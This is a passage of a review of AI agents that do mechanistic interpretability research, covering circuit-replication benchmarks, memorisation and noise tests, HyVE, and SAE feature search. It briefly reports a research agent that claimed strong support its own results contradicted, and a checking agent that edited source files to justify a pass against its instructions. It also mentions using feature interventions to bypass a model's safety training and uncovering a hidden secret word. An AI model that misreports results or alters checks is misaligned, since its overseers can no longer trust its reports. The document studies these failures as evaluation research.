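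2. It proposes two to five hypotheses and designs experiments to tell them apart, stating the purpose of each.
3. Software runs the experiments and returns the results. The agent revises its hypotheses and continues until it settles on a final one.
4. Once every component has a description, a separate prompt asks for the components to be sorted into groups with a shared function.

The agents rely mainly on three tools. The first shows where an attention head attends. The second, the logit lens, treats a component's output as the model's final output and lists the tokens it promotes. The third is activation patching, which the instructions require.

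The instructions also contain a good deal of human experience. They explain how to read the result of a patch and tell the agent to test whether a component carries meaning or position, a distinction that Wang and colleagues had to work out for the S-inhibition heads. A researcher starting on an unfamiliar circuit might not know to test for it.

One run concerned head 9.9, a name mover in the IOI circuit. In initial measurements, the head attended mostly to the recipient and promoted that name. The agent's hypotheses included that the head picks out whoever is not acting, and that it just attends to names early in the sentence. The agent tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head identifies human recipients by attending to the person who isn't acting.

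That is close to the published account, but it attributes to head 9.9 a selection that the S-inhibition heads perform. An agent that looks at one component at a time can easily make this mistake. The agent also concluded that the head encodes position rather than the name's identity, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that name movers copy whichever name they attend to. It added that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim none of its experiments had tested.

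Haklay and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge how well such descriptions matched the published ones. They measured accuracy on each component's function, the assignment of components to groups, and each group's function. They ran the same tests on a one-shot baseline, which used the same language model but had to explain the results it was given without designing further experiments.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls. Its explanations agreed with the published ones well enough to look competitive with human work, though far from perfectly. It had no consistent advantage over the one-shot baseline, so either the extra experiments added little or the accuracy scores could not detect what they added.

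### Errors in the published explanations

Some disagreements came from problems with the published human explanations. One attention head labeled a "previous token" head in the literature attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 examples. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for contradicting the published label.

Haklay and colleagues found a larger problem in the entity-tracking circuit. The published explanation groups 40 heads as "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the output. The agent's and the baseline's explanations of several of these heads conflicted with the published one, so the researchers checked all 40 on 500 examples.

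Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. Head 15.5 did so in 90% of examples, and its top prediction was never a wrong object from the prompt. Head 24.5 did so in 17%, and its top prediction was a wrong object in 66%. Head 14.13 attended most to the correct object in 2%.

A single description clearly doesn't fit all 40 heads equally well, though these figures don't prove that the published group is wrong. A head can pass on useful information from a token that gets only its second-highest attention, and heads may work together in ways that separate measurements miss. The description was part of an explanation of a large circuit. A broad label was probably good enough for that purpose, but it is much less suitable as an answer key for individual heads.

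### Getting the right answer for the wrong reason

Comparing final explanations also leaves out how the agent reached them. Haklay and colleagues saw their agent test hypotheses on new prompts and revise them, which the baseline could not do, but the scores did not measure this. An agent that ran a poor experiment and reported the expected conclusion anyway would not lose points.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) asked a research agent to replicate published interpretability studies. A second agent, MechEvalAgent, then read the code, reran the experiments and compared the results with the written claims. In the replication of the IOI study, the research agent reported that its evidence strongly supported the hypothesis. But its own code showed that the circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, compared with 87% for Wang and colleagues'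 circuit. The negative value means that, on average, the circuit alone slightly favoured the wrong name.

A judge who compared only the conclusion with the original paper might have passed this replication. Bai and colleagues suspect the research agent may have relied on what its language model had memorized of the published work.

The replication of the acronym study had a less obvious problem. The research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the model's, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it reran the test. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which was not disclosed. The original figure did not overstate the correlation, but readers could not have known what it measured.

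Across 30 pieces of research, some of them by people, MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had identified, plus 51 that they had missed. It missed the other 20, so its approval isn't sufficient. In one of those, a human noticed that a figure presented as an average over several tasks came from just one task. In early runs, MechEvalAgent also sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Checking the research process is more informative than comparing conclusions, but an automated checker also needs supervision.

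### Memory and informed guesses

Published circuits are also flawed as tests because the language model may have been trained on descriptions of them. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without experiments or web access. It correctly listed all three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads, both previous token heads and all four induction heads. It also listed the three correct duplicate token heads, plus two extra. GPT-5, the judge, recalled parts of the circuit too, though less accurately.

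Memorisation would have been easy to miss, because Claude did not mention during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. One exception was a one-shot description of head 9.9 that called its behaviour a "name mover" pattern. Neither system reproduced the published explanation perfectly, but an imperfect score doesn't rule out memorisation.

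Claude said every time that it did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit. Asked to describe it anyway, Claude suggested that early heads link each object to its box, later heads find the box named in the question, and the last heads copy the object to the output. This is broadly similar to the published mechanism, but Claude named no specific heads. Its rough guide to where such heads are found went no higher than layer 11, while the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29.

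A model can make this guess without having read the paper, because the prompts reveal the task and a transformer has a limited number of plausible ways to solve it. Asking the model whether it remembers a circuit therefore can't rule out guessing. The problem is worst for broad descriptions of what a group of heads does, which are easier to guess than the exact role of one head.

### Corrupting the evidence

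To find out whether the systems were using their experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results. For each measurement, they shuffled the values and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

noisy result = (1 − α) · original result + α · shuffled result.

The system receives the true result when α = 0 and only the shuffled one when α = 1. If it were reproducing the circuit from memory, corrupting the result should make little difference, because the prompts and the head's number stay the same.

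The researchers tried seven noise levels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with three runs at each level. Accuracy on each component's function changed little at lower levels but fell sharply for both systems once α passed 0.7. Memory alone therefore can't explain their performance.

The lower levels are harder to interpret. If the logit lens gave "Mary" a probability of 90% and shuffling moved it to "gravel", the input at α = 0.6 would show about 36% for "Mary" and 54% for "gravel". "Gravel" makes no sense in the sentence, and on another prompt the shuffle will probably promote a different irrelevant word. A system with no information about the IOI circuit could therefore still detect that each head keeps promoting the recipient's name. A system that had memorized the circuit would also do well, so stable accuracy could come from either reading the data or recalling the circuit.

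The sharp drop at high noise doesn't exclude memorisation either. The agent is instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may follow them when they flatly contradict what the language model remembers. When the results are clean and agree with the published account, memory could still help it choose between hypotheses. The test shows that the evidence affects the score, but not how much of the original score came from it.

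### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also tried to score the groups without human explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions.

They swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (key and query, KQ) separately from those that determine what it writes (value and output, OV). Name movers and negative name movers, for example, differ mainly in the second. After each swap, the researchers compared the new next-token probabilities P with the original ones Q using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence:

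JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q) / 2.

The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ averages the effects of the two swaps:

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV).

If swapping the KQ weights gives a divergence of 0.04 and swapping the OV weights gives 0.09, the distance is ½ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.25. The researchers measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 examples.

They then computed a silhouette score for each grouping, as Arora and colleagues did for ADAG. A head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. For example, a = 0.25 and b = 0.40 give a score of 0.375. A negative score means the head is more interchangeable with heads from another group than with those in its own.

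| Task | Random | Expert | Agent, mean | Agent, best | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

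Greater-Than is missing, presumably because all its heads belong to one published group and the other group consists of MLP layers.

The human groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which is independent evidence that people had found some real structure, but on the coloured-objects task their score was barely above zero. The agent's average was higher than the baseline's on the two IOI tasks and lower on the other three, so by this measure too the extra experiments brought no consistent gain.

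The best runs look much better. On acronyms, both systems' best runs scored 0.30, well above the human 0.16, and the baseline's best IOI run matched the human score. On entity tracking, even the best run scored far below the human grouping. These comparisons favor the software because each sets the best of several attempts against a single human grouping. The acronym circuit also has only eight heads, so moving one can change the score a lot. Still, the test could help a researcher choose between runs when there is no published answer.

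The researchers also checked whether runs with higher silhouette scores agreed more with the published groups. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.74. It was between 0.32 and 0.51 on three other tasks, but only 0.03 on IOI in Pythia-160M. This check is useful but somewhat circular, because it tests the new measure against the published human groups, whose reliability was in question.

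In the swap test, two heads that barely affect the output will seem interchangeable even if they do different things. Two heads that do the same thing may also fail the test if they sit in different layers and read different kinds of input. The test checks only how the heads are grouped, so a set of heads can pass even if the description of what they do is wrong. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that addresses only some of the pitfalls.

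### When the human answer is uncertain

If an agent's explanation matches the published one, the agent may have worked it out, remembered it or guessed it. If the two differ, either could be wrong. An accuracy score doesn't show which of these is the case, so a high average over six famous circuits is weak evidence that an agent could explain a circuit nobody has studied.

Replication is more useful for finding errors in particular cases. When strong experiments support the human account, as they do for the copying done by name movers, an agent that contradicts it is probably wrong. When the evidence is weaker, a disagreement is a reason to run another experiment. Haklay and colleagues discovered in this way that many value fetchers don't behave as described. The agent's answers were valuable there because they differed from the published ones, but a replication score would penalize them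 for that difference.

Researchers can also score an explanation by whether it predicts the results of new experiments. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this for unexpected behaviour in language models in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, checking predictions against the actual effects of editing the prompt. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted these effects no better than agents that had only read the transcript. This method avoids relying on human explanations, which can be unreliable, but an agent may be able to predict behaviour without knowing the model's internal mechanism.

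Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, dropped both IOI tasks from their benchmark because of the risk of memorisation. They used circuits whose function is known from how the models were built, so the answers do not depend on a published human analysis or a famous example that the agent could recall.

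## Agents tested on circuits whose function is known

Researchers know a circuit's function for certain if they specified it before building the network. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, and Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two models compiled this way. Compiled networks differ a lot from trained ones, so for *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more natural networks to contain the same circuits. Khan and colleagues then labelled the components of 84 of these networks and tested whether agents could explain them.

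### From a program to a transformer

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Select-aggregate operations choose which positions to read and average their values, as an attention head does. Tracr translates each operation into a block of weights, arranges the blocks in layers, and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.

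One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP layer first writes 1 at every "x" and 0 everywhere else. An attention head then attends equally to the current and all earlier positions, and averages the 1s and 0s.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| MLP output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions the head averages | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
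| Head output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input, one holds the MLP's result and one holds the fraction. No two variables share a dimension, so someone who knows the program can say what each number means. But this separation, along with weights that are mostly zero, makes the model unrealistic, so an interpretability tool might succeed on it and fail on a trained network. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a "minimum bar".

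They also tried to make the models more realistic by training them to use a smaller residual stream. The fraction model still worked with six numbers per position. A model that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but it switched to a different way of encoding where each number should go. The original program no longer described that model exactly, so after compression the known answer was partly wrong.

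### Training a more natural network

To keep the answer intact, Gupta and colleagues train the new network to match the compiled model under activation patching as well as in normal use. They pair each component of the known circuit with a component in the same layer of the new network, which also has spare attention heads. Training penalises the new network in three cases:

- It gives the wrong output on an ordinary input.
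- Patching one of its paired components has a different effect from the same patch in the compiled model.
- Patching a component outside the circuit changes its output.

Suppose the compiled fraction model outputs 0 and 0 on "a a". If we patch in its MLP's values from a run on "x a", the outputs become 1 and 1/2. The new network's outputs must change in the same way when we patch its paired MLP, and must not change when we patch a spare head.

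The third penalty was new. With only the first two, components outside the intended circuit performed some of the computation. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks with all three penalties until the networks passed every patching test on held-out data. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that GPT-4 wrote the programs, including those from an earlier collection.

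The weights of the new networks are distributed much like those of naturally trained ones. ACDC's behavior on natural networks was also closer to its behavior on the new networks than on compiled ones. But the resemblance has limits. In a comparison of search methods, EAP did poorly on the new networks, although it had done well on the known IOI circuit in the MIB benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. EAP's poor results may therefore be due more to how the networks were made than to the method itself.

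The known circuit is also guaranteed only for the kind of patching used in training. When the researchers instead replaced outputs with zeros (zero ablation), components outside the circuit also affected the result. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, though zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) found that networks sometimes learn such simple programs without being forced to. They extracted RASP programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way on algorithmic tasks. The programs were often simple and readable when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in its training data. This result makes the test circuits less artificial as examples of small algorithmic networks, but provides little evidence about language models.

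### Labels for 163 components

Khan and colleagues traced each component of the 84 networks to the line of the program it implements, wrote a short description of its role, and gave it one of five tags. The resulting benchmark, *AgenticInterpBench*, has 163 labelled components.

| Tag | Type of component | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | MLP | 15 | Detects a property of the current token and gives a yes-or-no signal |
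| Mapper | MLP | 72 | Transforms the value at each position separately |
| Combiner | MLP | 33 | Merges two or more earlier signals |
| Aggregator | Attention head | 32 | Summarises several positions, for example as a count |
| Router | Attention head | 11 | Copies content from one position to another |

In the fraction network, the MLP is an indicator and the head is an aggregator. An agent receives the list of components and five input-output examples, but not the program or a description of the task. It has to tag and describe each component, then say what the whole network does.

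### The HyVE loop

Khan and colleagues built an agent called HyVE, short for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain", which studies one component at a time:

1. **Observation.** The agent plans what to measure, writes Python code to inspect attention patterns or activations, and summarises the results. It may not intervene on the network yet.
2. **Hypothesis.** It proposes what the component computes, at which positions, and what this contributes to later components. It hasn't seen the five tags at this point, so it can't tailor its hypothesis to them.
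3. **Validation.** It designs an intervention, predicts the result and runs the experiment. It then has to declare the hypothesis supported or refuted, and its instructions favour "refuted" when the result is ambiguous.

When an experiment refutes a hypothesis, the agent returns to the second step with a note of what the experiment ruled out. If its third hypothesis also fails, it keeps that one as a tentative explanation and moves on. Once it has studied every component, it assigns the tags, writes the descriptions and infers the task.

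On the fraction network, HyVE, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, first compared the MLP's outputs for different tokens. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, which were all within 0.07 of each other. The agent guessed that the MLP detects "x". To test this, it replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for a "c", which had 97% of the expected effect. The reverse swap had 99%. The agent correctly tagged the MLP as an indicator.

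One of the agents' descriptions of the attention head was right that the head computes the running fraction, but wrong that it attends mainly to positions with an "x". In the program, the head attends equally to all positions so far. If it attended only to the "x" positions in "x a c x", it would average two ones and output 1 instead of the correct 1/2.

The agent's validation plan for this head could not have revealed the mistake. The agent proposed replacing the head's output with its average and checking whether the effect depended on the fraction. This test could show that the network needs the head to compute the fraction, but not where the head attends.

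### Scores for four language models

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the written answers, and the researchers used the lower of their two scores. Each component description received 0 if wrong, 1 if partly correct and 2 if correct, and the researchers rescaled these scores to between 0 and 1. Both judges were also among the four models tested, but they ranked the models identically on task accuracy, and the combined scores agreed well with human ratings.

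| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description quality | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code runs without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that called every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, without running any experiments. Qwen3-Coder, the smallest of the four models and the only open one, scores barely higher than this. Description quality is harder to score well on with a default rule like this, and the best score of 0.59 means the average description was slightly better than partly correct.

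### Plans and code

To find out where the agents went wrong, the researchers looked more closely at 17 components from ten tasks. For each of the three commercial models, the hypothesis followed fully from the observation in 16 of 17 cases. For Qwen3-Coder, this was true in only seven cases, and the model often added details for which it had no evidence.

The commercial models differed much more in how they tested their hypotheses. Two people rated each plan from 0 to 2 on whether the proposed experiment would test the claim. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen3-Coder 0.71. But GPT-5.4's code ran without errors only 52% of the time. Claude's code did so 93% of the time, though its experiments left part of the hypothesis untested.

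The agent could see the error message after a failed run and had up to five attempts. Even so, GPT-5.4 left more components without a supported hypothesis than the other two commercial models. Many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as giving a table of numbers the wrong shape or miscounting positions because of the marker at the start of the text. Better software for running the experiments might therefore help GPT-5.4 considerably. Claude's weakness would be harder to fix this way, because its code already works.

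The plan ratings are rough, since the two raters' agreement was only 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 also came first when the two language-model judges, one of which was GPT-5.4 itself, rated every plan in the benchmark.

### Leaving out a stage

Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without its observation stage and then without its validation stage. Both changes lowered task accuracy for all four models.

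| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HyVE | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| No observation | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| No validation | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

The drops for Claude and Gemini are large enough to take seriously, but those for GPT-5.4 could easily be noise, because its task accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.04 across three runs on a smaller set of tasks. The component scores usually fell a little too. Without validation, Claude's tag accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.73 and its description quality from 0.58 to 0.51.

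This is better evidence that experiments help than Haklay and colleagues found with their agent. But an agent that never tests a hypothesis still gets most of the score.

### Right answers without experiments

The researchers then compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same information, but Claude Code had no prescribed workflow. HyVE did better on tags and descriptions, and the two tied on task accuracy at 0.767.

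Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

One of the examples for the fraction task maps "c x a" to 0, 1/2 and 1/3, and a person could probably guess the rule from a few such lines. HyVE can also guess the rule this way, since its instructions for the final summary are to trust the examples over its own findings about the components when the two conflict. Task accuracy therefore largely measures how well a language model spots patterns in inputs and outputs. This applies to Gemini's 0.83 as well, the highest score on the benchmark.

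Guessing the task correctly can still be useful. Barez and colleagues point out that an agent that studies only a model's behaviour may explain it well enough to predict what the model does in new cases. But the explanation would be the same for two networks that compute the fraction in different ways, and the reason to study the circuit is to tell such networks apart.

Scoring the components separately helps but doesn't solve the problem, because a plausible guess about an MLP can also be right. An evaluator would have to check whether the agent ran an experiment, whether it worked and whether it tested the claim. These checks are also difficult to automate because, as Tan points out, researchers don't yet have tools to evaluate automated evaluators. The low agreement between the two people who rated HyVE's plans suggests that even human evaluators lack a clear standard. Khan and colleagues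 recommend accepting an explanation only after a successful causal test and keeping failed experiments visible to human reviewers.

### How much the known answers cover

The circuits in the benchmark average 1.94 components, and the largest has ten. They count, sort and match tokens, and each network does only one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on large language models. That claim seems too strong given the trouble with EAP. Lindner and colleagues also warn that some methods may depend on properties that only real models have. Success on the benchmark is weak evidence that an agent could explain a circuit of dozens of heads.

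The agents also don't have to find the circuit. In a real study, the search may include irrelevant components or miss important ones, and the agent would have to notice. HyVE's instructions describe every component on its list as causally relevant, and in the benchmark this is true by design. (Benchmarks of open-ended research, such as *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), set broader problems.)

The known answers are more reliable about what a component contributes than about how it works, because the training method controls how patching a component affects the output but not what happens inside the component. A trained head could in principle compute the running fraction with a different attention pattern from the one in the program, and an agent that accurately described the head's actual pattern would then be scored lower.

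### Addition in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues tested whether HyVE works on a naturally trained language model, using addition in Llama-3-8B. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had studied how this model completes sums of three numbers, written A + B + C =, in *All for One*. They removed as much communication between tokens as they could without harming performance.

For the first 15 layers, almost half of the total, the researchers replaced each token's representation with its average over many other sums containing the same token in the same place. This removed any information the representation held about the other numbers. In the next two layers, only the last token could receive information from the others, and the remaining layers had to complete the calculation using that token alone. Every token could still attend to the marker at the start. The reduced model correctly answered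 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right.

That explains where information moves, but not what each component does. Khan and colleagues selected ten components and worked out their roles with interventions on 99 sums that the full model answers correctly. They deliberately included four late components that the model doesn't need but whose outputs point towards the answer.

| Component | Role according to the researchers | Accuracy without it |
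|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | Carries A to the last token | 0.19 |
| Head 15.13 | Carries B | 0.37 |
| Head 15.3 | Carries C | 0.75 |
| Head 15.31 | Backup for C | 0.98, or 0.41 if 15.3 is also missing |
| Head 16.1 | Second backup for C | 0.12 if 15.3 and 15.31 are also missing |
| MLP 20 | Builds something useful for the sum | 0.74 |
| MLP 29 and MLP 31 | Point towards the answer but are redundant | 1.00 and 0.99 |
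| Heads 26.3 and 28.18 | Point towards the answer but are redundant | 1.00 |

Three people rated HyVE's descriptions against these roles. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight were correct and two partly correct. With GPT-5.4, six were correct, three partly correct and one wrong. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, one was correct, two were partly correct and seven were wrong.

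Gemini's main mistake was treating signals that correlate with the answer as causes of it. This is an easy mistake to make with MLP 31. Removing this MLP hardly affects accuracy, yet the logit lens shows the correct sum among its top five tokens 57% of the time. Its output promotes the three original numbers and the sums of pairs almost as strongly. If Khan and colleagues kept HyVE's usual instructions, the agents were told that every component on the list was causally relevant, which would have encouraged this error. This can't fully explain Gemini's seven wrong descriptions, since at least three concerned components outside the redundant four.

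Claude's work on head 16.1 shows how a causal test can correct a plausible but wrong explanation based on an attention pattern. Claude saw that the head attends mostly to C and guessed that it was a main carrier of C. Removing the head had no effect on accuracy, so Claude rejected this hypothesis and proposed that the head was a backup. Claude then removed the head together with 15.3 and 15.31, and accuracy fell much further than when it removed only those two.

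This is a single circuit with ten components, so the exact ranking of the models means little. The answers also aren't known by construction, as they are for a compiled program. Khan and colleagues wrote the component labels themselves, using the same kinds of experiments that HyVE can run. Memorisation is less likely because Mamidanna and colleagues' paper came out after the three models' reported training cutoffs. Ziyu Yao co-wrote both that paper and Khan and colleagues' paper.

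The researchers showed that the model depends on MLP 20 and that this layer's output is neither the answer nor the sum of any two of the numbers. They could not say what it does compute, and called it a "latent arithmetic feature builder". An agent that found a more precise explanation might well have scored lower than one whose explanation was as vague as this label.

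## Agents given an open research question

HyVE was given a list of components and told that every one of them mattered. A researcher starting a new investigation has no such list and must decide what is worth asking, which part of the model to examine and which inputs to try. In 2026, several teams let agents make some of these decisions. The more freedom an agent has, the harder its results are to check, because there is less likely to be a known answer to compare them with.

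### One feature out of 131,072

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, a benchmark from September 2026, people still choose the subject. The agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, and a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It must find which of the autoencoder's 131,072 features best represents the concept. The agent writes up to 64 test texts per request, and software returns either the features that respond most strongly or the activations of features it specifies. The agent can repeat this as often as it likes before submitting a feature. It has no network access, so it can't look up what others have said about the features. The researchers ran ten agents on 20 such tasks, three times each.

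The expert baseline for each task is a reference feature from Neuronpedia. Some, including the one for cats, are presets that the site offers for steering. The researchers chose the rest by what they call standard expert curation, comparing candidates on texts about the concept and on contrasting texts. The agents' results were therefore compared with curated features, not with what a person found by doing the same search under the same conditions.

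Each submitted feature gets three scores:

- **Rank** measures how prominent the feature is when the model reads about the concept. The researchers sort all features by activation and note the average position of the submitted feature, r, and of the expert one, r_exp. The score is 100 × 2r_exp / (r + r_exp), so a tie gives 100.
- **Activation** measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts, including near misses such as an English text about the Portuguese language. If p is the chance that a random text about the concept activates the feature more than a random control text does, the score is 100 × (2p − 1), or zero if that is negative.
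- **Steering** measures whether the feature can make the model express the concept. The researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes, and GPT-4o rates the replies from 0 to 4. The score is the gain over the better of two controls (no steering and a random direction), as a percentage of the four points.

| Agent's model | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
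|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents' features separated concepts almost as well as the expert features. With Kimi K3's features, a text about the concept scores higher than a control text about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the expert features. The agents' features were much less effective for steering. The best agent's features raised the rating by 1.3 points out of 4, while the expert features raised it by 2.3.

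A lack of research skill explains at most part of the steering gap. The agents had no steering tool during their search, so they chose features without seeing how those features affected the model's output. The researchers also tuned the steering strength for the agents' features to keep the replies coherent, but left the expert features at their preset strength. The expert features had been published as steering presets, so they presumably steer well. The gap still shows that a feature can reliably detect a concept without being able to produce it in the model's output.

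The rank score can also be very low for a feature that works well. On the Portuguese task, Sol submitted a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert feature (88.8 against 85.0), but its rank score was 4. If the expert feature always ranked first, Sol's feature would score that low with an average rank of 49th out of 131,072. Sol's average score for the task was 64, compared with 95 for the expert feature.

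Other failures were clearly errors of reasoning. Claude Opus 5 wrote sensible controls for a Portuguese feature, then submitted one that responded more strongly to an English sentence (4.5) than to the Portuguese version (3.8). GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms and chose one that reached 70 on a medical history with no symptoms in it, which it dismissed in its report as negligible. On the cat task, however, Opus 5 worked as a careful researcher would. It tested a candidate that responded to sentences about cats on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", found that it responded to those too, and rejected it because it was detecting the letters "cat".

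Running more tests did not reliably help. Sol wrote an average of 115 texts per task, while Kimi K3 wrote 39 and had the best overall score.

### Questions about an attribution graph

Finding a feature doesn't show what the model does with it. An attribution graph contains some of that information, but it may have hundreds of nodes, and only a few are relevant to any particular question. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), a paper accepted at two workshops of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a group of agents that search the graph to answer a person's question. The person asks it in plain language, for example "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?"

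The agents are off-the-shelf language models with no extra training. They read the graph through tool calls and follow its edges over several steps. Each kind of task has a "skill", a written prompt plus the tools the task needs, such as one for steering transcoder features. Researchers can add a new kind of task by writing a new skill.

In an invented example, a classifier has labelled a biography "nurse", and someone asks whether the label depends on gender. An agent requests the strongest inputs to the output node and gets a feature for hospital words and one for female pronouns. It traces the pronoun feature back to the word "she". To test whether this feature affects the label, the agent sets it to zero and sees whether the label changes. The agent doesn't need to read the parts of the graph that deal with punctuation or dates, whereas a program that groups the whole graph would have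 to sort those too.

Tan, Kabir and colleagues tested Circuit Oracle on three tasks. The first was to detect spurious features in the circuits behind probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The second was to uncover a secret word from a model fine-tuned to hide it. The third tested whether intervening on features could bypass a model's safety training. On all three, it did at least as well as task-specific methods that did not use the graph.

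This is good evidence that the system is useful, but an agent can get the right answer on such tasks without a correct account of the circuit. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post about an earlier method for removing spurious features, gives an example. The task was to infer a person's profession from a biography without relying on gender. The researchers deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a probe on the first layer of a very small model. The probe was right 93.7% of the time, and 89.2% of the time for the group on which it did worst. If removing a few words solves the problem, an agent could solve it by finding the features for those words, without learning anything about how the model combines them.

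The secret word task is useful because its answer is known. But an agent that finds the word has shown only that it can be read from the model's activations, not how the model avoids writing it. A failure can also be ambiguous. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. After training on models with a secret word, they could identify the word but would not reveal it. Circuit Oracle's agents are less likely to have this problem because they were not trained on the model they study.

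The comparison with other methods also does not show how much the graph contributed, because those methods lack a graph but differ from Circuit Oracle in other ways too. A more direct test would give the same agents a graph with its edges shuffled. If they did just as well, they would be relying on the descriptions of the features rather than the connections between them.

### A search through 1,000 graphs

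Someone still has to give Circuit Oracle a question. Patel and colleagues tested whether software could find graphs worth asking about. They collected 1,000 passages of one or two sentences from Wikipedia, filtered out those where the next word was too predictable or too dull (such as "the"), and made an attribution graph of Gemma 2 2B for each remaining passage. Their pipeline grouped and labelled the features. GPT-5.4 then used several criteria to rate how interesting each graph was, and the researchers used the ratings to pick ten for people to review. The reviewers found two of the ten interesting.

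The first example came from the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Many of the active features related to rivers and streams, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers had the model continue, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that the river features reflect planning. In the second example, the model was asked for the Academy Award that a film had won. It answered "Animated", but the graph also contained groups for documentaries and other categories, as though the model was computing several answers at once.

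Both are hypotheses about the model, and the first has a simpler alternative. A road that follows "the North ..." is probably following a river, so the river features might only help the model choose "Fork" and not reflect a plan for the words after it. One could distinguish the two explanations by suppressing the river features after "Fork" is fixed and checking whether the model still writes about a river, or by tracing what those features contribute to the later words. Lindsey and colleagues ran a steering test of this general kind before claiming that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes.

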